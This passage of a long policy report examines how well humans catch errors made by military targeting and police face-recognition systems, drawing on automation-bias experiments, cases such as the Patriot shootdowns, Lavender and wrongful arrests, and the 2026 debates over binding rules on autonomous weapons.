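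Fear of blame can also make people follow advice they doubt. A radar operator who wrongly dismisses a missile warning may get comrades killed and will have to explain why they ignored the system, while one who acts on a false warning can say they followed the system and their training. Kahn and colleagues also cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. This may encourage caution if a weapon needs an operator's approval to fire, because doing nothing prevents the attack, but not if it fires unless someone stops it.

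### Experiments with military decision aids

The largest experiment on this question, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from what they believed was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

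People changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, the rate depended on their background in AI, a measure that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background changed their answers 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with a modest background and fell to 16% for those with the most. They conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

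However, many participants had good reason to take advice and change their answers, since on average they got only 53% of the practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing. The estimate for the most knowledgeable people is less certain, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. They counted only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of rounds, compared with 9.0% for civilians. These percentages appear to include rounds in which the AI was right, judging by the number of rounds counted. Using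 a statistical model, the researchers estimate that cadets followed the AI in 8.3% of the rounds in which it was wrong, compared with 18.2% for civilians.

The cadets were clearly harder to mislead than the civilians, but the reason is uncertain. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, which may have made them more careful. They were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice aircraft right compared with 52% for the civilians. The researchers adjusted for the difference in skill, but the cadets also volunteered for course credit and took part three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar.

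Cadets were no better than civilians at accepting the AI's correct recommendations. They rejected them in 44.4% of trials, compared with 45.1% for civilians. This probably overstates how much they distrusted the AI, because the figure seems to include people whose first answer already matched the recommendation, so they had nothing to change.

Both experiments may underestimate automation bias because participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas someone reviewing a list of targets sees the machine's choice first. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own. The experiments also measured only errors of commission.

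Other experiments may overestimate the bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. Studies in which experts did something close to their normal work found much weaker evidence of bias, or none. That is encouraging for armed forces with well-trained analysts, although experts in hospitals and offices rarely work under fire.

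### Experiments with face matching

Even in good conditions, the average person is wrong 20% to 30% of the time when judging whether two photographs of strangers show the same person, according to Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. They showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. After answering, participants saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system and could change their own. They knew the system would be right 92.3% of the time.

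The system's verdicts made participants more accurate, especially when they had seen the faces for only two seconds. But they were less accurate than the system alone, so they must have overruled some of its correct verdicts. When the system was wrong, participants did worse than they had without it. This result depends on a few pairs of faces, because the system made only six errors. An earlier version of the experiment, with an easier test, showed the same pattern, but it was not statistically significant.

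A better algorithm can leave reviewers with harder mistakes to catch. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested 801 untrained people on photographs of different people whom commercial algorithms had wrongly matched. The reviewers caught some of these errors, but fewer when the algorithm's security setting was stricter. A strict setting rejects all but the closest resemblances, so the remaining false matches are lookalikes who are likely to fool people too.

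Reviewers were also better at catching some algorithms' errors than others', though all four were about equally accurate. A police force could therefore choose software partly for how easily its officers can spot its mistakes. Edakoth and colleagues picked the most similar pairs at each setting, so ordinary false matches may be easier to spot. But their reviewers had high-quality photographs and unlimited time, which officers often lack. The reviewers also did not see the algorithm's verdict, so the study measures how well people can tell faces apart but does not test for automation bias.

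*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* tested the bias more directly. Its 149 participants compared a criminal's face with those of three candidates whom software had supposedly found. Each candidate had a randomly assigned confidence score, and participants thought the faces with higher scores looked more like the criminal. All the candidates were innocent, but 74% of participants picked one. In a second task, random biographical details replaced the scores, and 57% picked an innocent person. Participants more often chose the candidate who had supposedly committed similar crimes. Since the scores changed how similar the faces looked, asking people to look more carefully might not have helped.

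Face-matching experiments typically use equal numbers of matches and mismatches, as Hua and colleagues did, but very few travellers at a real border carry someone else's passport. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports that Megan Papesh and Stephen Goldinger found people significantly worse at spotting mismatches when these were rare, but that two other studies did not find this.

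The face-matching results fit a broader pattern. Wilson and colleagues discuss a review of more than 100 studies, by Michelle Vaccaro and others, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone. The combination lost accuracy when the AI was better than the people and gained when the people were better. Adding a reviewer to a very accurate system can therefore make the final decisions less accurate. This does not mean that AI made people worse at their jobs, because the review did not compare the combination with people working unaided but with whichever of the two was better.

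### An illustration: reviewing 1,000 proposed targets

In a hypothetical example, software proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of which are wrong. A reviewer rejects half the wrong targets and mistakenly rejects 5% of the right ones. This leaves 50 wrong targets and 855 right ones, so 5.5% of the 905 approved targets are still wrong. The table shows what happens if the reviewer catches a different share of the wrong targets but still rejects 5% of the right ones.

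| Wrong targets caught | Targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 950 | 95 | 10.0% |
| 20% | 935 | 80 | 8.6% |
| 50% | 905 | 50 | 5.5% |
| 80% | 875 | 20 | 2.3% |
| 95% | 860 | 5 | 0.6% |

A reviewer who catches 5% of the wrong targets does no better than someone who rejects targets at random. Rejecting 50 targets may look diligent, but the error rate stays at 10%. To judge whether its reviewers are effective, an armed force therefore needs to know which targets they reject, not just how many.

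Suppose engineers then improve the software so that only 10 of its 1,000 proposals are wrong, and reviewers come to trust it so much that they catch only two of the errors. Eight wrong targets get through instead of 50, so a more accurate machine can still reduce mistakes despite automation bias. But if the software also lets the force consider 10,000 targets instead of 1,000, and the error and catch rates stay the same, 80 wrong targets get through. More attacks then hit the wrong people than before the improvement, even though the software is wrong a tenth as often.

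### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. British investigators found that the Patriot system had mistaken the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so its operators had less information than they should have. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they were trained to react quickly and trust the system.

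On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready. Because they were set to fire automatically, they fired. The people involved apparently did not realise that they were starting an attack, whereas in the first case a person had approved the mistaken attack.

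Horowitz and Kahn describe the two shootdowns as a cascade of human and machine failures, which the organisation made easier by relying on the automated settings by default. The crews had some reason to trust the system. Patriot batteries also engaged nine real ballistic missiles during the invasion, and hesitating over one of those could have killed many soldiers.

But the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 missions, more than 4,000 for every missile the batteries engaged. With that much traffic, even a system that very rarely mistakes an aircraft for a missile will eventually do so. A setting designed for a heavy missile attack was a poor choice for these conditions, and commanders could have changed it before any operator had to make a decision in one minute. The two cases can't be used to estimate how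 often Patriot crews correctly held their fire, because those decisions don't lead to inquiries.

### Lavender

In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, reported on the Israeli army's Lavender system, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the war in Gaza the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army had reportedly checked a sample and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The people it wrongly marked included some with only a loose connection to an armed group, or none. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and the main check was reportedly that the target was a man.

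If those claims are right, the review was near the bottom of the range in the illustration. Checking that a target is male would catch the software confusing a militant with his wife, but it would not protect a male police officer or aid worker whose phone calls resembled a militant's.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the legal requirements. Kahn and colleagues also doubt the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, they think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

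That explanation bears more on who was responsible than on how many targets were wrong. If commanders accept a one-in-ten chance that a target is not a militant, an analyst can follow every rule, spend hours on the review and still approve many wrong targets. The officers spoke anonymously and may have known only part of the process, and the army has an interest in denying their account. Outsiders cannot calculate what share of Lavender's mistakes analysts caught without records of which targets it proposed and which ones analysts rejected.

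### Ukraine and the 2026 war with Iran

Even less is known about human review in other recent wars. According to Kahn and colleagues, Ukraine uses software called Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine data from battlefield sensors and recommend actions. The American equivalent, the Maven Smart System, uses computer vision and other AI to help find targets. Before 2026, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps reportedly used it to match a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

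In the war with Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Kahn and colleagues consider such software a key part of how American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time.

These reports are reasonable evidence that AI made targeting faster, but they contain no figures on how many proposed targets officers rejected or how many approved targets later turned out to be wrong. Officers who receive information sooner might use the extra time to check it, or they might approve more targets. As the illustration shows, approving more targets can cause more wrong attacks even if the software improves.

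### Wrongful arrests after face matches

Police often describe a face match as a lead that an officer must verify. Guidelines from an association of American police chiefs call the human comparison of faces "arguably the most important" step, according to *Peepers & Pixels* (2025).

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, an innocent man, in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop and held him for about 30 hours. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) recounts that a Michigan State Police examiner had compared a still from the shop's security video with 243 candidates from face recognition software and chosen Williams, who was ranked ninth. The examiner had exercised judgment instead of simply accepting the top-ranked candidate, and still chose the wrong man.

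Police then showed Williams's photograph, with five others, to a security contractor who had seen only the video, and she picked him. Her choice did not independently confirm the software's match. Face recognition software searches a huge collection of photographs for people who resemble the suspect. If police put one of those people in a lineup with others chosen less carefully, a witness may well pick the lookalike and repeat the software's mistake.

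The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to false face matches as of March 2026. One man spent 17 months in jail. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. The surveillance footage showed a woman who was not pregnant, a difference that takes no training in face comparison to notice.

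The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, had earlier counted seven people misidentified this way, six of them Black, according to *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025).

The country makes millions of arrests a year, and these nine cases are only the ones that lawyers, journalists or courts discovered. Some people may have pleaded guilty without learning that software had picked them out. Nobody has a full count of police face searches either, so the cases can't be used to calculate an error rate. They do show that officers sometimes skip required checks. In 2025 The Washington Post reported that 15 police departments had arrested people after face matches without other evidence linking them to the crime, usually against department policy.

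### What helps people catch mistakes

Training helps if it teaches the right skill. Hua and colleagues note that professionals who have simply spent years matching faces may be no better than novices, while specially trained facial examiners are reliably better. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* cites an experiment in which people made errors more than half the time when matching unfamiliar adult faces. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* reports that professional examiners were right about 70% of the time when they searched for a person among eight similar passport photographs, though the older software used in that test may have selected different lookalikes from today's.

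More time also helps, but only up to a point. People are less accurate when they see faces for two seconds instead of ten, but without a deadline most decide in five or six seconds. In a study of Australian government face examiners by Rebecca Heyer and colleagues, faster judgments were more accurate, perhaps because the easy cases took less time. Examiners in that study also made more false identifications and fewer correct ones when they searched longer lists of candidates. Shortening the list may therefore help more than extending the deadline. The list that included Williams was more than twice as long as the longest in that experiment.

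An overseer also needs information that does not come from the machine. A reviewer can judge two faces before seeing the software's score, and a colleague can hold back the suspect's criminal record until the comparison is finished. Edakoth and colleagues cite research in which people and algorithms judged faces separately, and combining their judgments improved accuracy. For an arrest, independent evidence could be a phone record or an alibi. When Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024, it agreed that police could not arrest anyone based solely on a face match or on a lineup that directly followed one. For an air strike, the independent evidence might come from a second sensor or a scout who has seen the building. These checks take time, which is a disadvantage if the target is a missile launcher about to move.

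A second reviewer can help for similar reasons. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (2025) cites work showing that pairs of people are better than individuals at matching unfamiliar faces. In the illustration, if a second reviewer had the same catch rate and made mistakes independently of the first, the number of wrong targets would fall from 50 to 25. About 837 targets would remain, 3.0% of them wrong. The benefit can disappear if both reviewers trust the same faulty information, as with the two analysts in the surveillance example. The second reviewer may also be less careful if they know a colleague has already approved the target.

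Some mistakes are almost impossible to spot one case at a time. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which 528 people chose between job applicants with help from a biased AI system. Participants accepted the system's bias unless it was obvious. Someone reading one applicant's file, or one target's, cannot see that the software consistently treats a group unfairly. Gaube and colleagues therefore recommend adding "systemic" oversight, in which people monitor many decisions together and can have the system redesigned or retrained. This could reveal, for example, that a targeting system often flags doctors because they receive calls from wounded fighters, though too late to protect the first doctors it flagged.

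Mitchell and colleagues suggest deliberately slowing users down at important decisions, rotating overseers before they tire, and having them keep practising the task without AI. The proposals are sensible, but the paper includes no tests of them.

### What institutions gain from weak review

In a 2022 paper, the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. According to Wilson and colleagues, he concluded that the policies rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If they can't, an oversight rule can do harm by helping to "legitimize" a flawed system. For example, a police force that is refused permission to arrest people based on a computer match alone might get permission by promising that an officer will check every match, and then make many of the same arrests.

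Defenders of oversight can reply that a weak check is better than none. In the illustration, a reviewer who catches only one wrong target in five still prevents up to 20 mistaken attacks. Green's argument is strongest when legislators would have banned the software without the promise of review. The fair comparison is then with having no software, so all 80 remaining mistakes count against it.

Elish argues that an operator who takes the blame for a mistake acts as a "moral crumple zone", protecting the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Official accounts stressed the operators' errors, but a light in the control room had misled the operators about a stuck valve. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, not that the valve had closed.

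In 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Arizona killed a pedestrian. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over when needed, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The case only partly fits Elish's argument, because investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, which she could have avoided. But they also criticised Uber for failing to guard against automation complacency, a well-known risk when someone monitors a machine that seldom needs help.

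If both arguments are right, institutions may have little reason to find out whether their reviewers are effective. A nominal reviewer helps them get approval for a system and gives them someone to blame when it fails. Green would require agencies to show evidence that their proposed oversight works, and to get democratic approval, before they adopt an algorithm. Critics could object that this would delay systems that, even with poor oversight, make fewer mistakes than the people they replace. Armed forces would also resist publishing their error rates.

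Agencies could measure how many mistakes their reviewers catch. Airports insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. An intelligence agency could similarly insert targets it knows to be wrong into its analysts' queues, either in training or in live work with a safeguard that blocks any attack on them. Keeping the results secret would not satisfy Green, but commanders would at least know whether reviewers catch 20% or 80% of the wrong targets.

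## Whether the limits should be binding law

If only an agency's own policy requires it to test its reviewers, its leaders can stop the tests whenever they choose. Much of the human oversight of military AI has the same weakness. The Pentagon can rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons, and a supplier can give up the limits in its contract to keep a customer. Law is harder to undo because more people must agree to change it. Binding limits on weapons could come from an international treaty, which diplomats have discussed in Geneva since 2014, or from a national statute, such as one now before the US Congress. The Geneva talks don't cover domestic surveillance, so binding limits on it depend mainly on national law.

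### The road to the Review Conference

The UN weapons convention regulates particular weapons by adding protocols. Existing protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Campaigners want a new protocol on autonomous weapons or, if the convention's members can't agree on that, a separate treaty.

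In 2021 the convention's members asked their expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to a UN report. In 2023 they gave it until 2026 to formulate the elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group met for ten days a year and could adopt its report only by consensus. Stop Killer Robots complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* that this tied the convention to a low level of ambition for three years.

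According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, the number of states willing to negotiate based on the group's draft still rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week of talks in March 2026, partly because a group of African states joined.

Votes in the UN General Assembly suggest even wider support. In its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, 161 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024, according to Stop Killer Robots. The figure was 156 in 2025 and 163 in October 2026. The committee decides by majority, so the objectors couldn't block these resolutions, but the resolutions aren't binding.

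The votes also overstate support for a treaty. The 2025 UN General Assembly resolution asked states to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations", wording that a government preferring voluntary rules could accept. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots counted 130 states in favour of a binding instrument, well below the number that voted for the resolution two months later.

### What states agreed in November

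The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Delegates disagreed about how long the next stage should take and whether its result should be legally binding.

| Proposal | Time allowed | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | One year | Yes |
| The conference's Swiss chair | Two years | Yes |
| United States | Five years | No |
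| Agreed text | Two years | Left open |

Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to the Banner and Backbone newsletter *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, which compares press reports. The United States had made its five-year proposal in a working paper on 4 November.

Russia did the most to slow the talks. On the first day it objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, which forced delegates to meet informally. On Thursday it repeatedly demanded changes to the draft report, some of them unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia was filibustering, while the American delegates were looking for a compromise.

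Some countries at the UN talks on autonomous weapons rejected the word "negotiate", so the agreed text asks states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument by 2028. The expert group may recommend whether this should become a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible. A campaigner quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) called the decision "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

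States had already used the word "elaborate" in 2021, but only about "possible measures". They have now agreed to produce an instrument, which is some progress. However, that instrument could still be a voluntary code, so governments that want nothing stronger have not conceded anything.

#### France, Germany and China

Press reports conflict on where France and Germany stood. The Guardian listed both, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye, among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. NPR counted both among at least 50 countries calling for a strict timetable to agree binding rules. According to Antena 3's Romanian article *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, the Guardian's report also described European states in general as supporting a new protocol or open to one.

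In a 2022 working paper with five other European states, France and Germany proposed outlawing autonomous weapons that operate completely outside human control and regulating the rest. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reports that after the previous Review Conference, in 2021, the Swiss delegation, speaking also for Germany, regretted that some countries had misused the consensus rule to block change. At this year's conference, HeadTopics reports, France sought support for a mixture of binding and non-binding measures, which reporters could describe as either support for binding rules or resistance to them. France therefore probably wanted some binding rules, but Germany's position in November remains unclear.

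China and Iran were also open to a new protocol, according to the Guardian report. But a country can support binding rules and still want weak ones. In 2022 China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by several features, including that no one could stop them once they had started. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so the ban would barely restrict them.

### How the consensus rule shapes the result

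The convention has 128 members, and any one of them can block a decision, so supporters of a treaty need a text that the most reluctant government will accept. At the expert group's last session, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours editing the draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*.

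The rule also lets governments avoid taking a public position. If Russia is already blocking a treaty, another country that dislikes the idea can stay quiet. Procedure can block progress as effectively as a veto. The convention's annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, and delegates skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

The convention's last protocol banning a new type of weapon, blinding lasers, dates from 1995. The Guardian reported that the convention had adopted no new law on weapons in 30 years, but this leaves out a 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded munitions.

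Consensus has an advantage, because rules that Russia and the United States accept would cover many of the weapons that matter most. The American delegation has argued that states need, and can get, both quality and consensus. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, Austria has warned that adopting a low-quality definition just to get consensus could damage the discussion "for decades or even centuries". A weak protocol could do harm if governments treated everything it did not ban as approved.

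Supporters of a stronger text could get around the rule through Article 8 of the convention, which lets any member propose a new protocol and requires the UN to convene a conference if a majority agrees. A majority is 65 members, and according to Stop Killer Robots, 66 have already said they are ready to negotiate from the expert group's text. Some of them might not want to negotiate against the wishes of the military powers, which could refuse to join any resulting protocol. States could also negotiate a separate treaty outside the convention, as they did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008.

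### The US defence bill for 2027

Congress could bind the Pentagon without waiting for the international talks in Geneva. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill by 18 votes to 9, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. Arms Control Today reports that the draft's rules on autonomous weapons mostly follow a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted.

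The draft would write the Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and add the requirements for supervision, a way to stop an attack and records of how the weapon chose its targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep its review of new autonomous weapons by senior officials, so a defense secretary could no longer abolish it with a memo.

Other provisions deal with weapon failures. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that the weapons work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. A new repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, so that engineers working on one drone could learn from an accident with another.

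The draft would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, an idea that members of both parties proposed in 2023. It wouldn't ban the use of AI to help choose nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. Under the draft, a president with a few minutes to respond to an attack might therefore make the decision personally but choose from a list of targets drawn up by software.

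The committee still urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and provides for a new command devoted to them. Its safeguards will cost money, but the administration has proposed cutting the testing office's budget by two-thirds. An office with too few staff might delay useful weapons or approve bad ones after a hurried test. The testing requirements that Arms Control Today describes concern whether the weapons work as expected. Congress could also require measuring how many of a weapon's mistakes its operators catch.

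The committee's text is less specific about domestic surveillance than rival bills from Democratic senators, including Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly. A general ban on unlawful surveillance might not cover location records bought from data brokers. If Congress wanted to stop the Pentagon from analysing those records with AI, naming such purchases in the bill would be safer.

#### Where the bill stands

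The House passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that most Democrats voted against it because of the war with Iran. The House bill includes a programme for reporting AI incidents, which overlaps with the Senate committee's repository. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that Senate Democrats had already blocked debate on the committee's bill, citing the war and the level of spending.

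Staff from both chambers began working on a compromise in September. As of 17 November, the leaders of the armed services committees planned to meet for the first time the following week, and neither chamber was likely to vote before December, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Its list of the main unresolved issues does not include autonomous weapons. This may mean the rules are uncontroversial, but negotiators could also drop them without much public attention. If Congress doesn't finish the bill by early January, the next Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers, will have to start again.

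#### Who would enforce the statute

Even a clear statute would be hard to enforce through the courts. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a lawsuit over an American missile strike on a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, ruling that judges could not review the decision to attack. The family of someone killed by an autonomous weapon abroad would probably face the same obstacle. Congress would have to enforce most of the rules itself by asking questions, holding hearings and withholding money.

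President Trump made the first of these harder on 20 November. Banner and Backbone reports that he ordered federal contractors to notify the White House immediately when Congress asks about their government work, and that they may have to withhold information the White House considers privileged. Companies that disobey could lose their contracts. The White House says the order protects the confidentiality it needs to share sensitive information with contractors. But a committee investigating a drone that attacked the wrong people would need the manufacturer's test results, and the manufacturer would have a strong financial reason to let the White House decide whether to provide them.

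### What a treaty could add

The United States and Russia argue that humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, so states do not need a treaty. The American working paper adds that autonomous functions can help armed forces follow the law and reduce risks to civilians. Banner and Backbone found no testing data behind that claim in the coverage it reviewed.

Supporters of a treaty agree that existing law applies, but they object that governments interpret it differently, for instance on whether someone must be able to stop a weapon after launch. A treaty could settle such questions for the countries that join. It could also ban a weapon before it becomes common, as a 1995 protocol did with lasers designed to blind soldiers.

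A treaty may also influence countries that refuse to join. The United States never ratified the mine treaty, but over time it stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpile, according to NPR. It did not join the ban on cluster munitions either, but Textron, the last American company making them, announced in 2016 that it would stop. Textron blamed falling orders and the political climate.

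This influence has limits. In 2024 the United States agreed to supply anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all worried about Russia, gave notice that they would leave the mine treaty. Binding rules can fail when a government believes its survival is at stake. But leaving the treaty requires at least six months' notice, and these governments had to defend the decision in public. By contrast, an official can withdraw a policy memo overnight, and outsiders may not find out for months.

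### Verification and rivals who cheat

Inspectors can count missile silos, but they can't tell by looking at a drone whether it selects its own targets. A software update could let a drone that needed a person's approval attack without it. Governments would be reluctant to show their code to foreign inspectors, who in any case couldn't be sure that it was the code used in battle. The dispute over the Kargu-2 in Libya shows how hard it is to establish the facts even after an attack.

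Critics of a binding ban can point to the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. A country that obeyed a ban on autonomous weapons might similarly discover at the start of a war that its enemy had broken it.

Part of the answer is that inspectors would not have to find every violation. Investigators could examine drones that crash or fail to explode, and soldiers who defect could describe how their units used them. Treaty members could also require their own weapons to keep records like those in the Senate draft, so that a government could show that a person had approved a disputed attack. These methods would detect widespread use more easily than a secret stockpile. The mine treaty also works without routine inspections, but armies may be more tempted to cheat on a new treaty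 because autonomy may be worth much more to them than mines are.

How much a country gives up by obeying also depends on what the treaty bans. Under the campaigners' proposal, a country could keep its automatic missile defences and use autonomous drones against tanks, as long as people meaningfully controlled them. It would give up autonomous weapons that target people. This could be a serious loss for a country facing massed infantry while the enemy jams its drones' radio links. Supporters of the ban can't honestly promise that there will be no such loss, so they have to argue that protecting civilians and surrendering soldiers is worth it.

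The American working paper also warns that a treaty would create separate legal regimes for countries that join and those that don't, which could be awkward for allies who fight together. States have handled this problem before in the cluster munitions treaty, which lets its members take part in operations with countries that still use the weapons.

### Technology that changes faster than treaties

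The United States argues that governments can adopt non-binding rules sooner than a treaty and update them more easily. The 2023 declaration on military AI supports the first claim, since more than 50 states endorsed it within two years. A treaty written in 2014, when the Geneva talks began, might have focused on robots that follow hand-written rules and barely covered systems that learn from data.

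But Washington weakened its own argument by asking for five more years to write a non-binding instrument. Bonnie Docherty, an arms adviser at Human Rights Watch, rejected that timetable and said states can agree on treaties in 15 months, according to RBC-Ukraine. States negotiated the ban on cluster munitions in about that time, from the first conference in Oslo in February 2007 to the final text in Dublin in May 2008. But they did so outside the weapons convention, and the largest military powers did not take part. Fifteen months is therefore a realistic target for a treaty among willing states, but probably not for one that includes Russia.

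Careful drafting can also make a treaty last. The mine treaty defines a mine by what sets it off, so it covers devices nobody had invented in 1997. A ban on weapons triggered by a person's presence would likewise apply whatever software did the sensing. Rules about testing are harder to write this way because a good test for today's image recognition may be useless for a system that keeps learning after launch. States could put the lasting bans in a treaty and leave technical standards to guidance they revise every few years. The mixture France sought in November might have worked similarly.

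### Binding limits on surveillance

Cheating by rivals matters much less for a national law on domestic surveillance. A government that stops analysing its own citizens' location records does not lose a war because another government still watches its own population. It might miss an attacker, but legislators can weigh that risk regardless of whether foreign governments obey the same rule. Compliance is also easier to check, since courts can order agencies to produce records and auditors can inspect their systems, although agencies have sometimes hidden programmes from both for years.

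A bigger difficulty is that technology changes and laws can become outdated. The main American statute on access to stored emails dates from 1986, when companies seldom kept messages for long. It gave less protection to emails more than 180 days old, as if their owners had abandoned them. People now keep emails for decades. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the government needs a warrant for their contents, but Congress has never changed the 180-day rule.

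An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a law, as it did with Section 702. But if they fail to agree, the law's safeguards lapse along with the powers they were meant to control. Congress could instead regulate what the government learns, whatever the source. A statute requiring a warrant to track a person's movements over several days would cover phone company records, data bought from a broker, face recognition on street cameras and sources that do not exist yet.

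## What surveys find about public opinion

Polls in 2026 repeatedly found that most Americans want a person to make the final decision before a weapon kills someone, and that most object to the government using AI to watch the population at large. People with these views may still want the weapon, or may not think a company should be able to refuse the Pentagon. Press releases often treat these as one view, although the survey results show quite different levels of support for each.

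### Who ran the surveys

*Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports the earliest poll, taken on 25 February, two days before Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose donors include technology companies, published the report and commissioned the poll from the polling firm Morning Consult. Morning Consult's memo on the results opens with the Pentagon's "threats and ultimatums" against Anthropic.

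Groups that campaign on the issue sponsored two other polls. Morning Consult also carried out the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI safeguards. *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026), the group's press release, reports that the group's president and policy chief had just signed a letter asking Congress to investigate Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk. Data for Progress (2026), a progressive polling firm, asked likely voters whether the government should be able to force AI companies to cooperate. Its client, Demand Progress, which campaigns against warrantless surveillance, announced the results in *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026).

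A poll sponsored by a campaign group can still be accurate. The exact wording of both groups' questions is public, so anyone can check it, whereas the ITIF memo mostly paraphrases its questions.

The remaining pollsters were not campaigning on these two uses:

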